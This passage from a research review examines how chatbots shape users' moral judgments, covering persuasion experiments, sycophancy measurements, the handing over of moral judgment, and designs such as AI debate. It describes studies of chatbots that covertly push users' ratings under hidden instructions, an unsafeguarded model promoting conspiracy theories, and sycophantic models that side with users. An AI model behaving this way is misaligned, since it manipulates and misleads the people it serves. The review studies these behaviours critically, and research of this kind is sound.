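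The second study did include new questions, asking participants after the dilemmas to rate 11 policy proposals, including abortion rights, restrictions on gun ownership and the torture of terrorists. Lyu and colleagues estimated how much the duty-based model had raised people's duty scores and how strongly higher duty scores went with opposition to each policy, then combined the two estimates. By this calculation, the model lowered people's willingness to vote for all 11 policies and their agreement with ten of them. Significant reductions in agreement ranged from 0.22 to 0.52 points on a seven-point scale. The consequence-based model had no such effect on any policy. The researchers suggest that people who think more about duties are warier of actively approving something that might be wrong, and so prefer to leave existing policies alone.

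The calculation assumes that higher duty scores cause people to oppose the policies. But people who dislike harming others may oppose torture for reasons that the conversations didn't affect. An indirect effect like this can also appear when two groups support a policy equally, because the conversations may have affected support in other ways that cancel it out. The policy results are therefore only limited evidence that people applied a new principle to new questions.

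### A chatbot that always pushed towards the middle

Lyu and colleagues' models argued for one principle throughout. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, instead used a chatbot whose direction of argument depended on what each person thought. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly. After rating an act, participants talked to the chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again.

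For four of the acts, the chatbot had hidden instructions to change the person's rating while discussing the act. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random. For the other four acts, the conversation was about something harmless, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. Forty-seven participants rated all the acts again about two weeks later.

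| Chatbot's aim | Before | After the conversation | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judgment (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| More lenient judgment (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| None (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The chatbot was nearly always instructed to push ratings towards the middle of the scale, and ratings tend to move that way even without a chatbot. Someone who usually rates favouritism 7 might rate it 9 after a bad day at work. When she rates it again, she will probably give a number closer to 7. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it affects the most extreme ratings most.

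The control ratings can't rule this out, because their starting average of 5.58, near the middle of the scale, mixed high ratings with low ones, and any drift in opposite directions would have cancelled out. The paper's overall index of persuasion has a similar problem, because it counts any move in the chatbot's direction as positive for the persuasive conversations but lets rises and falls cancel out for the control conversations.

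Teng and colleagues reply by splitting the control ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below. Neither group changed significantly during the session, but the ratings the chatbot was trying to change did. This is good evidence that the chatbot had an immediate effect.

The reply is less convincing about the two weeks that followed. Over that time, the control ratings that had begun above 5 fell significantly, while those the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues conclude that regression affected only the control ratings and that the chatbot's influence lasted. But the control ratings may have just caught up with the ones the chatbot had lowered. Testing this would require comparing the total change from the first rating to the last, but they compare the two stages separately. For ratings that began below 5, the difference between the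 persuasive and control conversations in the second stage wasn't significant.

Participants also rated how much punishment each person deserved. The chatbot's arguments for leniency had no significant effect on these ratings, and its arguments for strictness raised them significantly only at the follow-up. If the chatbot had really convinced participants that the manager's favouritism was less wrong, they would probably have wanted a lighter punishment. But Teng and colleagues point out that they had told the chatbot to target immorality ratings, and that people treat punishment as a separate question.

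The chatbot's manner was much like that of the Socratic assistant Lara and Deckers proposed. Its instructions were to ask people for their reasons, avoid judging them and end each turn with a question. But it chose which considerations to raise in order to move people in a particular direction. It brought up foreseeable harm and the duties of a person's role to make them stricter, and motives and the pressure of the situation to make them more lenient. All of these considerations can be relevant, so the one-sidedness would have been hard to notice.

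### How much do the arguments matter?

In the footbridge and laptop experiments, adding an argument to a single piece of moral advice made no detectable difference. Arguments seem to matter more when people disagree about facts. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), an AI talked to people who believed a conspiracy theory. Their belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale when the AI argued with evidence, but by only 3.8 points when the researchers told it to persuade without evidence or reasoning. The AI still said the theory was false in the second case.

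Neither telling people that the AI would try to change their minds nor presenting the conversation as a debate made a detectable difference. The experiment could detect only large differences, but the result suggests that people were responding mainly to the content. That may be because the AI told them things they didn't know. In the footbridge dilemma, people already have all the facts, so an argument can only remind them of a consideration or change how much weight they give it.

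People can be persuaded by an argument's content even when its conclusion is false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had GPT-4o discuss conspiracy theories with people who were unsure about them. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief by 13.6 points when told to argue for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when told to argue against it. Participants rated its arguments for the theories as slightly stronger than its arguments against them, although about 91% of the theories in these experiments were false.

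Telling a standard version of GPT-4o to use only accurate claims reduced the rise in belief to 4.6 points, and the model argued against the theories about as well as it did without that instruction. In some conversations it refused to defend the theory, but in others it could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context.

People may also be impressed by how much an AI says. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters, in conversations about UK policies. The number of factual claims in a conversation, true or false, predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people thought they had been lied to.

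Most of this influence faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which reported an earlier experiment, found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. The differences between Lyu and colleagues' two groups were still 59% and 74% of their original size after two weeks, but a follow-up several months later might find much smaller differences.

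A chatbot might make up for this fading by repeating its arguments over many conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation with an AI that openly tried to persuade them. The covert arguments shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation by 21.

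The open conversation was devoted to persuasion, while the covert chatbot could argue its view only when the subject came up. The result therefore suggests that a chatbot's views have little effect on people who seldom raise the subject, but it doesn't show that hiding an argument weakens it. The nurse's situation is different if she asks directly about a moral problem, because the whole conversation is then about that problem.

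In most of these experiments, researchers also told the AI to take a side. Researchers disagree about whether an AI changes people's views without that instruction. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found no detectable effect on people's political views unless the model had instructions to argue for a position. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), voice conversations shifted opinions even without instructions to persuade.

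### Is this judgment at work or judgment replaced?

Felix Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). Persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation bypasses that process by deceiving them. By this standard, Lyu and colleagues' models look like persuaders because they argued openly for their conclusions. Teng and colleagues' chatbot is harder to classify because people could inspect its reasons but not its aim.

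Even open persuasion could replace a person's judgment if she takes the reasons on trust. A possible sign of this is that the model's setting determined which way people moved. Lyu and colleagues assigned the models at random, so the difference between the groups came from the model each person was given rather than from anything participants had worked out for themselves. If the nurse cares more about duties only because of a setting in her chatbot, it is hard to call the change her own.

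People can move in opposite directions after talking to an AI and still be using their judgment. If half of a jury hears only the prosecution and the other half only the defence, the two halves will probably reach different conclusions, even if every juror listens carefully. Philosophers have defended both duty-based and consequence-based ethics for centuries, so someone who hears a good case for only one of them has some reason to move towards it. The problem may be that people heard only one side, rather than that they weighed it badly.

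A careful juror would also notice that she had heard only one side and allow for the arguments she hadn't heard. The participants may have done this to some extent, but we can't tell, because none of the experiments measured how far their views would have moved without that allowance. The experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that people don't do it reliably, since their views moved about as far when the AI argued for a false theory as when it argued against one.

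People can also change their minds back. In the first of Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' experiments, the AI argued for a conspiracy theory. The researchers then told participants that it had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before the first conversation. The participants may have weighed the new evidence, or they may have believed whichever AI spoke last.

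An experiment could separate these explanations for moral questions by having every participant talk to both of Lyu and colleagues' models, half of them in each order. Participants who weigh the arguments should end up with similar views in either order, while those who defer to the latest speaker should end up closer to the second model's view. The researchers could then give participants new dilemmas and ask for their reasons, including the best objection to their own view. Lyu and colleagues and Teng and colleagues measured only verdicts and ratings, so their results can't show whether anyone understood the arguments well enough to do this.

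People also influence one another's values. A philosophy teacher who believes in duties may make her students more inclined to believe in them, and few people would say that she has replaced their judgment. None of these experiments compared an AI with a teacher, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that a single conversation with a champion debater shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and that the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more. When they limited an AI to human typing speed and message length, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against the AI, so its advantage seems to come largely from how much it can say.

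Influence alone doesn't show that someone has lost her judgment, since most education influences people too. It matters more whether she can still test what she has learned. Students can usually find out what their teacher believes, and next year they may have a teacher who disagrees. The nurse may not know which principle her chatbot favours, and if she takes every problem to it, she may seldom hear the case against that principle. Her colleagues may be using the same chatbot, so their second opinions could repeat the same argument.

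## What happens when people bring moral questions to chatbots in daily life?

In most of these experiments, researchers chose the moral question and often told the AI what to argue. Records of ordinary chatbot use show what moral questions people ask on their own. Researchers can also use these records to see whether people want a verdict or help reaching one, and how often chatbots simply agree with them.

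### Asking for a verdict

*LLMs as Oracles* also measured how often people ask an AI to judge for them and how often they ask it only to lay out considerations. Cheng and colleagues used a language model to sort about 68,000 messages from two public collections, WildChat and ThoughtTrace, into these two roles and six similar ones. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and ThoughtTrace contains conversations between 1,058 people and various models, collected in 2026.

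Most messages were about something else, such as coding or fiction. The table shows how often people with personal questions asked the AI for an answer rather than for help working one out.

| Type of question | WildChat | ThoughtTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding people and judging what is right or appropriate | Over 90% | Over 90% |
| Choosing what to do | 44% | 45% |
| Writing something, such as a message to a friend | 56% | 52% |

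People who bring moral questions to a chatbot therefore seem to ask for a verdict nearly every time, although the first row also includes questions such as "Why do I keep procrastinating?" and some judgments that aren't moral. The wording of a question is also a rough guide to its purpose. "Was I unfair?" is a natural way to start a discussion with a friend, and someone who asks a chatbot the same thing may go on to argue with the answer. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how people worded their questions, not what they did with the replies.

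Fifty-two Americans let researchers use software to analyse their ChatGPT or Claude histories, which held 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026. Among personal questions, the share that asked the AI to supply the answer rose over the period. In the last two years, the odds that a message asked for a judgment grew by about 49% a year for messages about work and learning, and by 31% a year for those about relationships.

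The earlier part of the trend is weak evidence, because the first three months contain only 82 messages from three people. In WildChat, requests for judgments rose as a share of personal questions, but not significantly as a share of all messages. The chatbots also changed between 2022 and 2026, so people may have asked for more judgments because the answers had improved.

Participants misjudged their own habits. Before seeing the analysis, they ranked getting help with a judgment as the second most common of the eight uses, but it came second to last in their messages. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent use. Afterwards, 35 expressed surprise, and one "felt a little gross". Nineteen planned to rely on AI less for answers of this kind, though about half of the group thought they were using AI about the right amount.

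Some of this mismatch may come from the survey's wording, which described the role as "Help me get more information to make a judgment". A person who asks "was I unfair?" and treats the reply as one opinion among several could honestly say that this describes her use. The software, which had only her message, would record a request for a verdict. The software also showed participants such requests under the heading "Tell me what to think or do", which may have added to their discomfort.

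Cheng and colleagues also tested whether people ask a chatbot for answers more readily than they would ask a person. They had 520 people discuss a personal decision with either an AI or what they believed was another participant, which was also an AI. People asked for an answer in 20.0% of messages to the acknowledged AI and 11.1% of messages to the supposed human. In first messages, the rates were 29.7% and 26.4%, a difference that could be due to chance, so the way the chatbot replied may have encouraged people to keep asking. Most of the overall difference came from requests for decisions rather than moral judgments.

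### When asking becomes handing over

A nurse who asks for one verdict has not given up judging for herself. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 for people who might be giving up their own judgment. They define value judgment distortion as making judgments that aren't true to one's own values. In their example, someone who cares about a forest talks to an AI about a plan to clear it and comes away thinking that economic needs should override protecting it.

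Transcripts seldom reveal what a person's values are, so the researchers measured the potential for distortion, which they say arises when people delegate moral judgments to the AI. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations, and Anthropic published the rates:

| Potential for distortion | What the user does | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Occasionally asks for Claude's opinion on values but keeps the final say | 1 in 70 conversations |
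| Moderate | Regularly relies on Claude to say what is right or wrong | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | Systematically hands over moral judgment | 1 in 2,100 |

Severe cases are rare, but at this rate a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 severe cases daily. The rates depend on what else people use Claude for. About 40% of the conversations involved software development, where moral questions seldom arise. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions.

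These figures are approximate. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but there are only four levels, including "none". An error of one level can mean rating a moderate case as severe, and moderate cases are ten times as common as severe ones.

In a typical case, a user described a partner's behaviour and asked "am I wrong?", and Claude called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's side. Users rarely disagreed with such verdicts.

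In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for value distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that a distorted judgment had actually occurred, but this is unsurprising because those signs often included expressions of regret. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

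In the main sample, Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user had clearly made a judgment against her own values. Their method could hardly have found one, because it relied on the user recognising the problem and telling Claude in the same conversation. If the nurse follows Claude's advice to keep quiet and regrets it a month later, the transcript may still end with "thanks, that helps". She may also never regret it, if her values have shifted.

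The method could also exaggerate the danger. The scale gives its best rating to conversations in which the AI offers several perspectives and imposes no judgment. A conversation in which someone repeatedly asks for verdicts gets a worse rating, even if she has good reason to distrust her own judgment and the advice is sound. Enoch and Sliwa would say that deferring may be right in such a case.

### Taking the user's side

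Sliwa's argument for consulting a friend works only if the friend is impartial. Chatbots often aren't, because of sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Other users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases. The sample left out people whom the forum had supported, so the test could not show whether the models were sometimes too harsh.

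The team then ran three experiments on how such endorsement affects people. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts where the forum had condemned the person's behaviour and GPT-4o had approved of it. Each read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that the researchers had set to either endorse or criticise their behaviour. All participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows the effect of endorsement compared with criticism.

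| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like reply | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply attributed to an AI or a person | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Among those whose adviser had criticised them, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose adviser had endorsed their behaviour.

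No group received a neutral reply, so these differences combine the effects of endorsement and criticism. Much of the gap could have come from the critical AI persuading people that they were wrong. The researchers had found that people often read "neutral" replies as approval, which makes a fair comparison hard to design. In the live chats, nobody knows who was at fault, so some people who felt less need to apologise may have been right.

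Participants rated the endorsing replies as better, trusted the AI that wrote them more, and were more willing to use it again. According to Fortune (2026), they considered the two kinds of reply about equally objective. A person who wants an outside opinion may therefore not notice that the AI has repeated her own.

The researchers varied which side the AI took but not whether it gave reasons, so they can't say how much the arguments mattered. They did find that replies that sided with the user were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. If the nurse writes that the mistake did no harm and that the family panics easily, a sycophantic chatbot could build a good case for silence from her description. Each reason might be sound, but she might not notice what was missing, since readers often overlooked omissions in the experiment with planted flaws.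 She would still favor silence and have better arguments for it, but no new reason to keep thinking about her decision.

An AI that argues back may not make people more independent. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng and colleagues analysed messages from 1,015 people who had used one of three chatbots for three weeks. One chatbot affirmed users, one challenged them, and a balanced one did neither. People asked for ready-made answers in 5.4% of messages to the affirming chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. Over the three weeks, users of the challenging chatbot increasingly asked it to judge whether things were right or appropriate. They may have come to see it as a stern but fair authority.

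Newer models seem to be less sycophantic. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their personal lives. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's view and 9% when they didn't, so someone who objects to Claude's answer may get one they like better.

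Anthropic used these patterns to train Claude Opus 4.7. When the models continued real conversations in which an earlier version had been sycophantic, Opus 4.7 gave sycophantic relationship advice half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data. The 9% figure is consistent with the 51% from the Reddit posts, because most people who ask for guidance haven't done anything that a crowd would condemn.

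### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution tells Claude to give balanced information on contested questions, generally not to volunteer opinions on hot-button issues, and to encourage independent thinking rather than reliance on Claude. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec tells models to describe the significant views fairly when a topic has several, but to say clearly that violations of fundamental human rights are wrong. It also warns them against flattering users or always agreeing with them.

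These rules fit a question about abortion better than they fit the nurse's question. Whether to tell a family about a harmless mistake isn't a hot-button issue, and Claude wouldn't be volunteering an opinion if she had asked for it. ThePrint also quotes Anthropic's standard for personal guidance, under which Claude should speak frankly, respect people's autonomy and avoid fostering more dependence than they want. Under that standard, Claude could presumably give a verdict every time to a nurse who wants one.

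How models reply also depends on what they assume the user wants. Cheng and colleagues took messages that had previously drawn a ready-made answer and had models decide, before each reply, whether the user wanted to work the matter out herself, learn something, or get a fast answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose "fast answer" 49% to 58% of the time, while small open-weight models chose it at most 8% of the time. The models gave fewer ready-made answers when told that the user wanted to work it out herself.

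Training on users' preferences could push models towards more directive replies, though perhaps only slightly. When 198 people compared ordinary replies with less directive ones, those who picked their favourite chose the less directive reply 46% of the time. Those asked to imagine wanting to develop their own interpretation chose it 53% of the time. Sharma and colleagues tested a model of the kind Anthropic uses to score replies during training. On 360 invented prompts, it neither rewarded nor discouraged replies that took over the user's judgment.

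### Has anyone measured a loss of moral skill?

Vallor warns of moral deskilling, in which people become less able to make moral judgments without the machine. A chat transcript can't show whether this has happened. Sharma and colleagues deliberately left such a decline out of their definition, which covers whether a person's judgment in a given situation reflects her values.

Researchers have found signs of skill loss in medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4%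 of the colonoscopies they performed without the AI.

The doctors may have become used to letting the AI direct their attention. But the study didn't randomly assign some doctors to work without AI throughout, so something else may have changed between the two periods. For example, the doctors performed many more colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, so they may have been more tired or hurried.

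AI can also stop people from acquiring a skill. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without one, but then scored 17% lower on an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided this harm. The students are more like a newly qualified nurse, who has faced few hard cases, than a nurse with 20 years on the ward.

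Neither study involved moral judgment, so the comparison could overstate or understate the risk to the nurse's. A doctor who stops looking for adenomas gets no other practice at it, whereas the nurse will still face moral choices at home and at work, often with no time to consult a chatbot. But a later examination can reveal an adenoma that a doctor missed, while the nurse may never learn that she overlooked something. She would therefore have less chance of noticing and correcting a decline in her judgment.

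No published study appears to have tracked people's moral skill over months of chatbot use. The donated histories cover nearly four years, but they record what people asked, not how well they judged. Lyu and colleagues tested people two weeks after their conversations, but measured which moral principles they favoured rather than how well they reasoned. There is evidence that people increasingly ask chatbots for judgments, but none yet on whether this makes them worse at judging for themselves.

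## Which ways of presenting reasons keep people thinking?

People will probably go on asking chatbots for verdicts, so researchers have looked for ways of presenting reasons that leave more of the thinking to the reader. Five of these designs would look quite different to the nurse:

| Design | What the nurse would see | How it might keep her thinking | What researchers tested it on |
|---|---|---|---|
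| Two-sided explanation | A verdict, with reasons for and against it | She has competing reasons to weigh | Science problems and other hard questions |
| Opposed advisers | One chatbot arguing for telling the family and one for silence | Each argument can expose gaps in the other | Claims about COVID-19 and technology |
| Cognitive forcing | A request for her own decision before any advice appears | She has a view to compare with the advice | Meal choices and writing plans |
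| Questions | "If the error did no harm, does it follow that the family needn't know?" | She has to supply the reasoning | The logic of divisive statements |
| Editable reasoning | The chatbot's steps, which she can change or delete | She checks each step against what she knows | Decisions that involve trade-offs |

Nearly all the evidence comes from tasks with a known right answer. The main exception is an experiment in which students discussed how to program a driverless car.

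### Reasons on both sides

Palod and colleagues tested five displays, including two-sided explanations, using mathematics and science problems, half of which the AI got wrong. A separate group of 25 people saw each display. Participants had finished high school but weren't experts, and they earned an extra 25 cents for each correct judgment.

One of the paper's tables gives the share of right answers that people accepted, called recall, and the share of all their judgments that were correct, called accuracy. Because half of the answers were wrong, accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of right answers people accepted and the share of wrong answers they rejected. If *w* is the share of wrong answers they accepted, then

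accuracy = (recall + 1 − *w*) ÷ 2

and therefore

*w* = 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy

For the two-sided explanation, that is 1 + 0.677 − 2 × 0.604, or about 47%.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.9% | 53.8% | 53% | 8 points |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 64.6% | 56.2% | 52% | 12 points |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 60.4% | 55% | 21 points |
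| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 58.3% | 58% | 17 points |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 60.4% | 47% | 21 points |

Palod and colleagues also report the acceptance rates directly, and those differ from the calculated ones by little more than a point.

The paper concludes that only the two-sided explanation really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But people who saw the reasoning trace were exactly as accurate as those who read the two-sided explanation. They just accepted more answers, both right and wrong.

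Palod and colleagues also claim that traces and one-sided explanations increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But false trust was highest for the answer alone, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for one-sided explanations, 41.9% for traces and 40.9% for two-sided explanations. They attribute the high figure for the answer alone to participants' limited knowledge, but participants in the other groups had the same limits.

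People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw two-sided explanations (47%). However, each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a rough 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 37% to 57%. Compared with the answer alone, two-sided explanations could have lowered the rate by as much as 20 percentage points or raised it by as much as 7. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because these intervals are calculated as if every judgment were independent, but each person made several.

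The results also varied with how much people thought they knew. Participants who thought they might solve a problem given more time were right 64.0% of the time with a two-sided explanation and 47.4% with the answer alone. Those who said they knew the answer immediately did worst with the two-sided explanation, at 61.5% compared with 80.0%. These subgroups are tiny, but the second result is plausible because a clever objection can make someone doubt a correct answer.

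A larger experiment found a similar effect when an AI was wrong. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions and told them that the AI was usually but not always right. Everyone could chat with the AI, and half first had to read its arguments for both possible answers. Those arguments made people more accurate when the AI was wrong, but not overall. The AI was right on three quarters of the questions, so a gain on the rest may have been too small to detect in the overall results, or people may have offset it by doubting some right answers.

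For the nurse, the case against telling the family might at least include the patient's wish for privacy. But the same chatbot writes both sides. If it recommends telling them and adds only that "the news may upset them briefly", she may feel that she has heard the opposing case, even though this version of it is feeble. Some questions also don't deserve two sides, such as whether to falsify the patient's chart, where a paragraph in favour would make a bad idea look respectable.

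*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a related idea, "Evaluative AI", Tim Miller's 2023 proposal that a system should give evidence for and against every option and recommend none. The nurse would then have no recommendation to accept without thinking, though she could still choose by counting the reasons on each side.

### Two advisers who disagree

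In a debate, a different AI argues for each answer and a person decides between them. Researchers developed the method to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The researchers hope a debater will find it easier to expose a false claim than to defend one.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate on claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the pandemic and 34 sceptics. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. In others, a single AI "consultant" argued for an answer the researchers had assigned, which was wrong about half the time. Participants could question the AIs, and each session took about 11 minutes.

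Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a consultant. The fall with a consultant was largest among people with mainstream views, from 63.4% to about 56%. Sceptics became more accurate with both methods, and the difference between the two was not significant for them.

When the consultant was right and disagreed with participants' first answer, 75% of them switched to its answer. When it was wrong, 51% of those who had started with the right answer still switched. The difference shows that participants were responding partly to the quality of the consultant's argument.

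The comparison depends on how often the consultant is wrong. The paper's figures imply that people ended up with the right answer in 84% of sessions when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. If a consultant is right a share *q* of the time, and people respond to it in the same way, their accuracy will be

0.84 × *q* + 0.37 × (1 − *q*)

This equals the debate's 70% when *q* is about 0.7. If the consultant is more reliable than that, people would do better listening to the consultant than judging a debate. A debate protects people best when the consultant is often wrong, and people can't agree on how often a consultant is wrong about moral questions.

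In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and unfamiliar facts about science and technology. One claim was about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported early research. The study split 507 participants across five conditions. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who dealt with a consultant.

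The debate group's rise is probably smaller than it looks. Each question had two possible answers, and the group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. The two groups finished about 9 points apart, and with roughly 100 people in each condition, that difference could be due to chance.

After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked some participants about a different claim on the same topic, which resembles giving the nurse a new case. Of these participants, 58.4% chose correctly, which was not significantly better than guessing. People may have learned which side won without learning much that they could use elsewhere.

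If the nurse watched two chatbots argue, the one defending silence would probably bring up the patient's privacy, and the other might reply that nobody has asked him what he wants. That exchange would show her what to find out. But if the chatbots debate only whether to tell the family, they may never suggest speaking to the patient first. Her debate also lacks an advantage of factual debates like the COVID-19 sessions, in which one side was defending something false and its opponent could point to the evidence. In the nurse's debate, everything both sides say could be true, and the better debater might win by describing its consideration more vividly.

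### Thinking before the advice arrives

Cognitive forcing changes when or how people read, whereas the two designs above give them more to read. The idea comes from medicine, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a doctor who is about to settle on the first explanation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice.

The 199 participants picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggestions. Some participants saw the advice immediately. Others faced one of three obstacles: deciding before they saw the advice, with the chance to revise afterwards; waiting 30 seconds for it; or clicking a button to see it. The obstacles' effects did not detectably differ, so the table combines them.

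| Picking out the right ingredient | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but participants still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than those who had never seen its mistake. Forcing made almost no difference to overall performance. Since the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, the figures imply that forcing lowered performance by roughly 5 points on the meals the AI got right.

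To see who benefited, Buçinca and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure "need for cognition", or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both high and low scorers pick out the right ingredient. But only the high scorers became significantly better at the whole task, which included finding the best substitute. Their success rate rose from 2% to 11%, compared with 3% to 6% for the low scorers. Forcing may therefore help least the people who most need a push to think.

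Users found the forcing designs more complex. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. Participants who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

Deciding first doesn't guarantee that people keep thinking, either. The dermatologists who checked an AI's citations had already given their own answers, and they still abandoned 17 of the 48 right answers that the AI contradicted. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites other work in which forcing made automation bias worse, and notes "alert fatigue" among doctors, who see so many warnings that they start ignoring them.

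Language models allow more specific interruptions. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind steps in the plan. Another had to say what would happen if a step changed. A third did both, and a fourth did neither.

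Suppose the nurse asks for help writing to the family, and the chatbot's plan is to describe the error, report the doctor's findings and apologise. The first kind of question might be "What does describing the error take for granted?" One answer is that the patient is happy for his family to know. The second kind might be "What would change if you left out the apology?"

People who looked for assumptions overrelied least, and significantly less than those who considered changes, who overrelied most. But neither group differed significantly from people who had no interruption, so the experiment shows that one kind of question is better than the other, but not that either is better than no interruption. Users thought the questions about changes were more helpful, although they were less effective.

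Once the nurse has committed to an answer, a chatbot can also reply to her reasoning instead of only defending its own. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues tested a version of this with 628 people in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024). Their system predicted what a person would probably choose and explained how the AI's choice differed. This improved people's ability to decide on their own more than one-sided explanations did, without making their assisted decisions less accurate.

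This result matters for moral deskilling because it concerns what people can do without the AI. In a moral version, the AI might tell the nurse, "You may think there is nothing to report because he wasn't harmed, but the family's trust doesn't depend on harm." That could teach her something she can use in later cases. It also treats her view as a misconception, which is fair when the AI has the right answer but presumptuous when the question is open.

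### Questions in place of statements

Before their work on misleading headlines, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested whether an AI could help people more by asking questions than by explaining (*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, 2023). They gave 204 people statements on socially divisive subjects and asked whether the logic was valid. Some people had no help, some read explanations from an AI that was always right, and some saw the same kind of information phrased as a question.

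In the nurse's case, an explanation might read: "It doesn't follow that the family needn't know, because people can care about an error that did no harm." A question would leave her to finish the reasoning herself: "If an error did no harm, does it follow that the family needn't know about it?"

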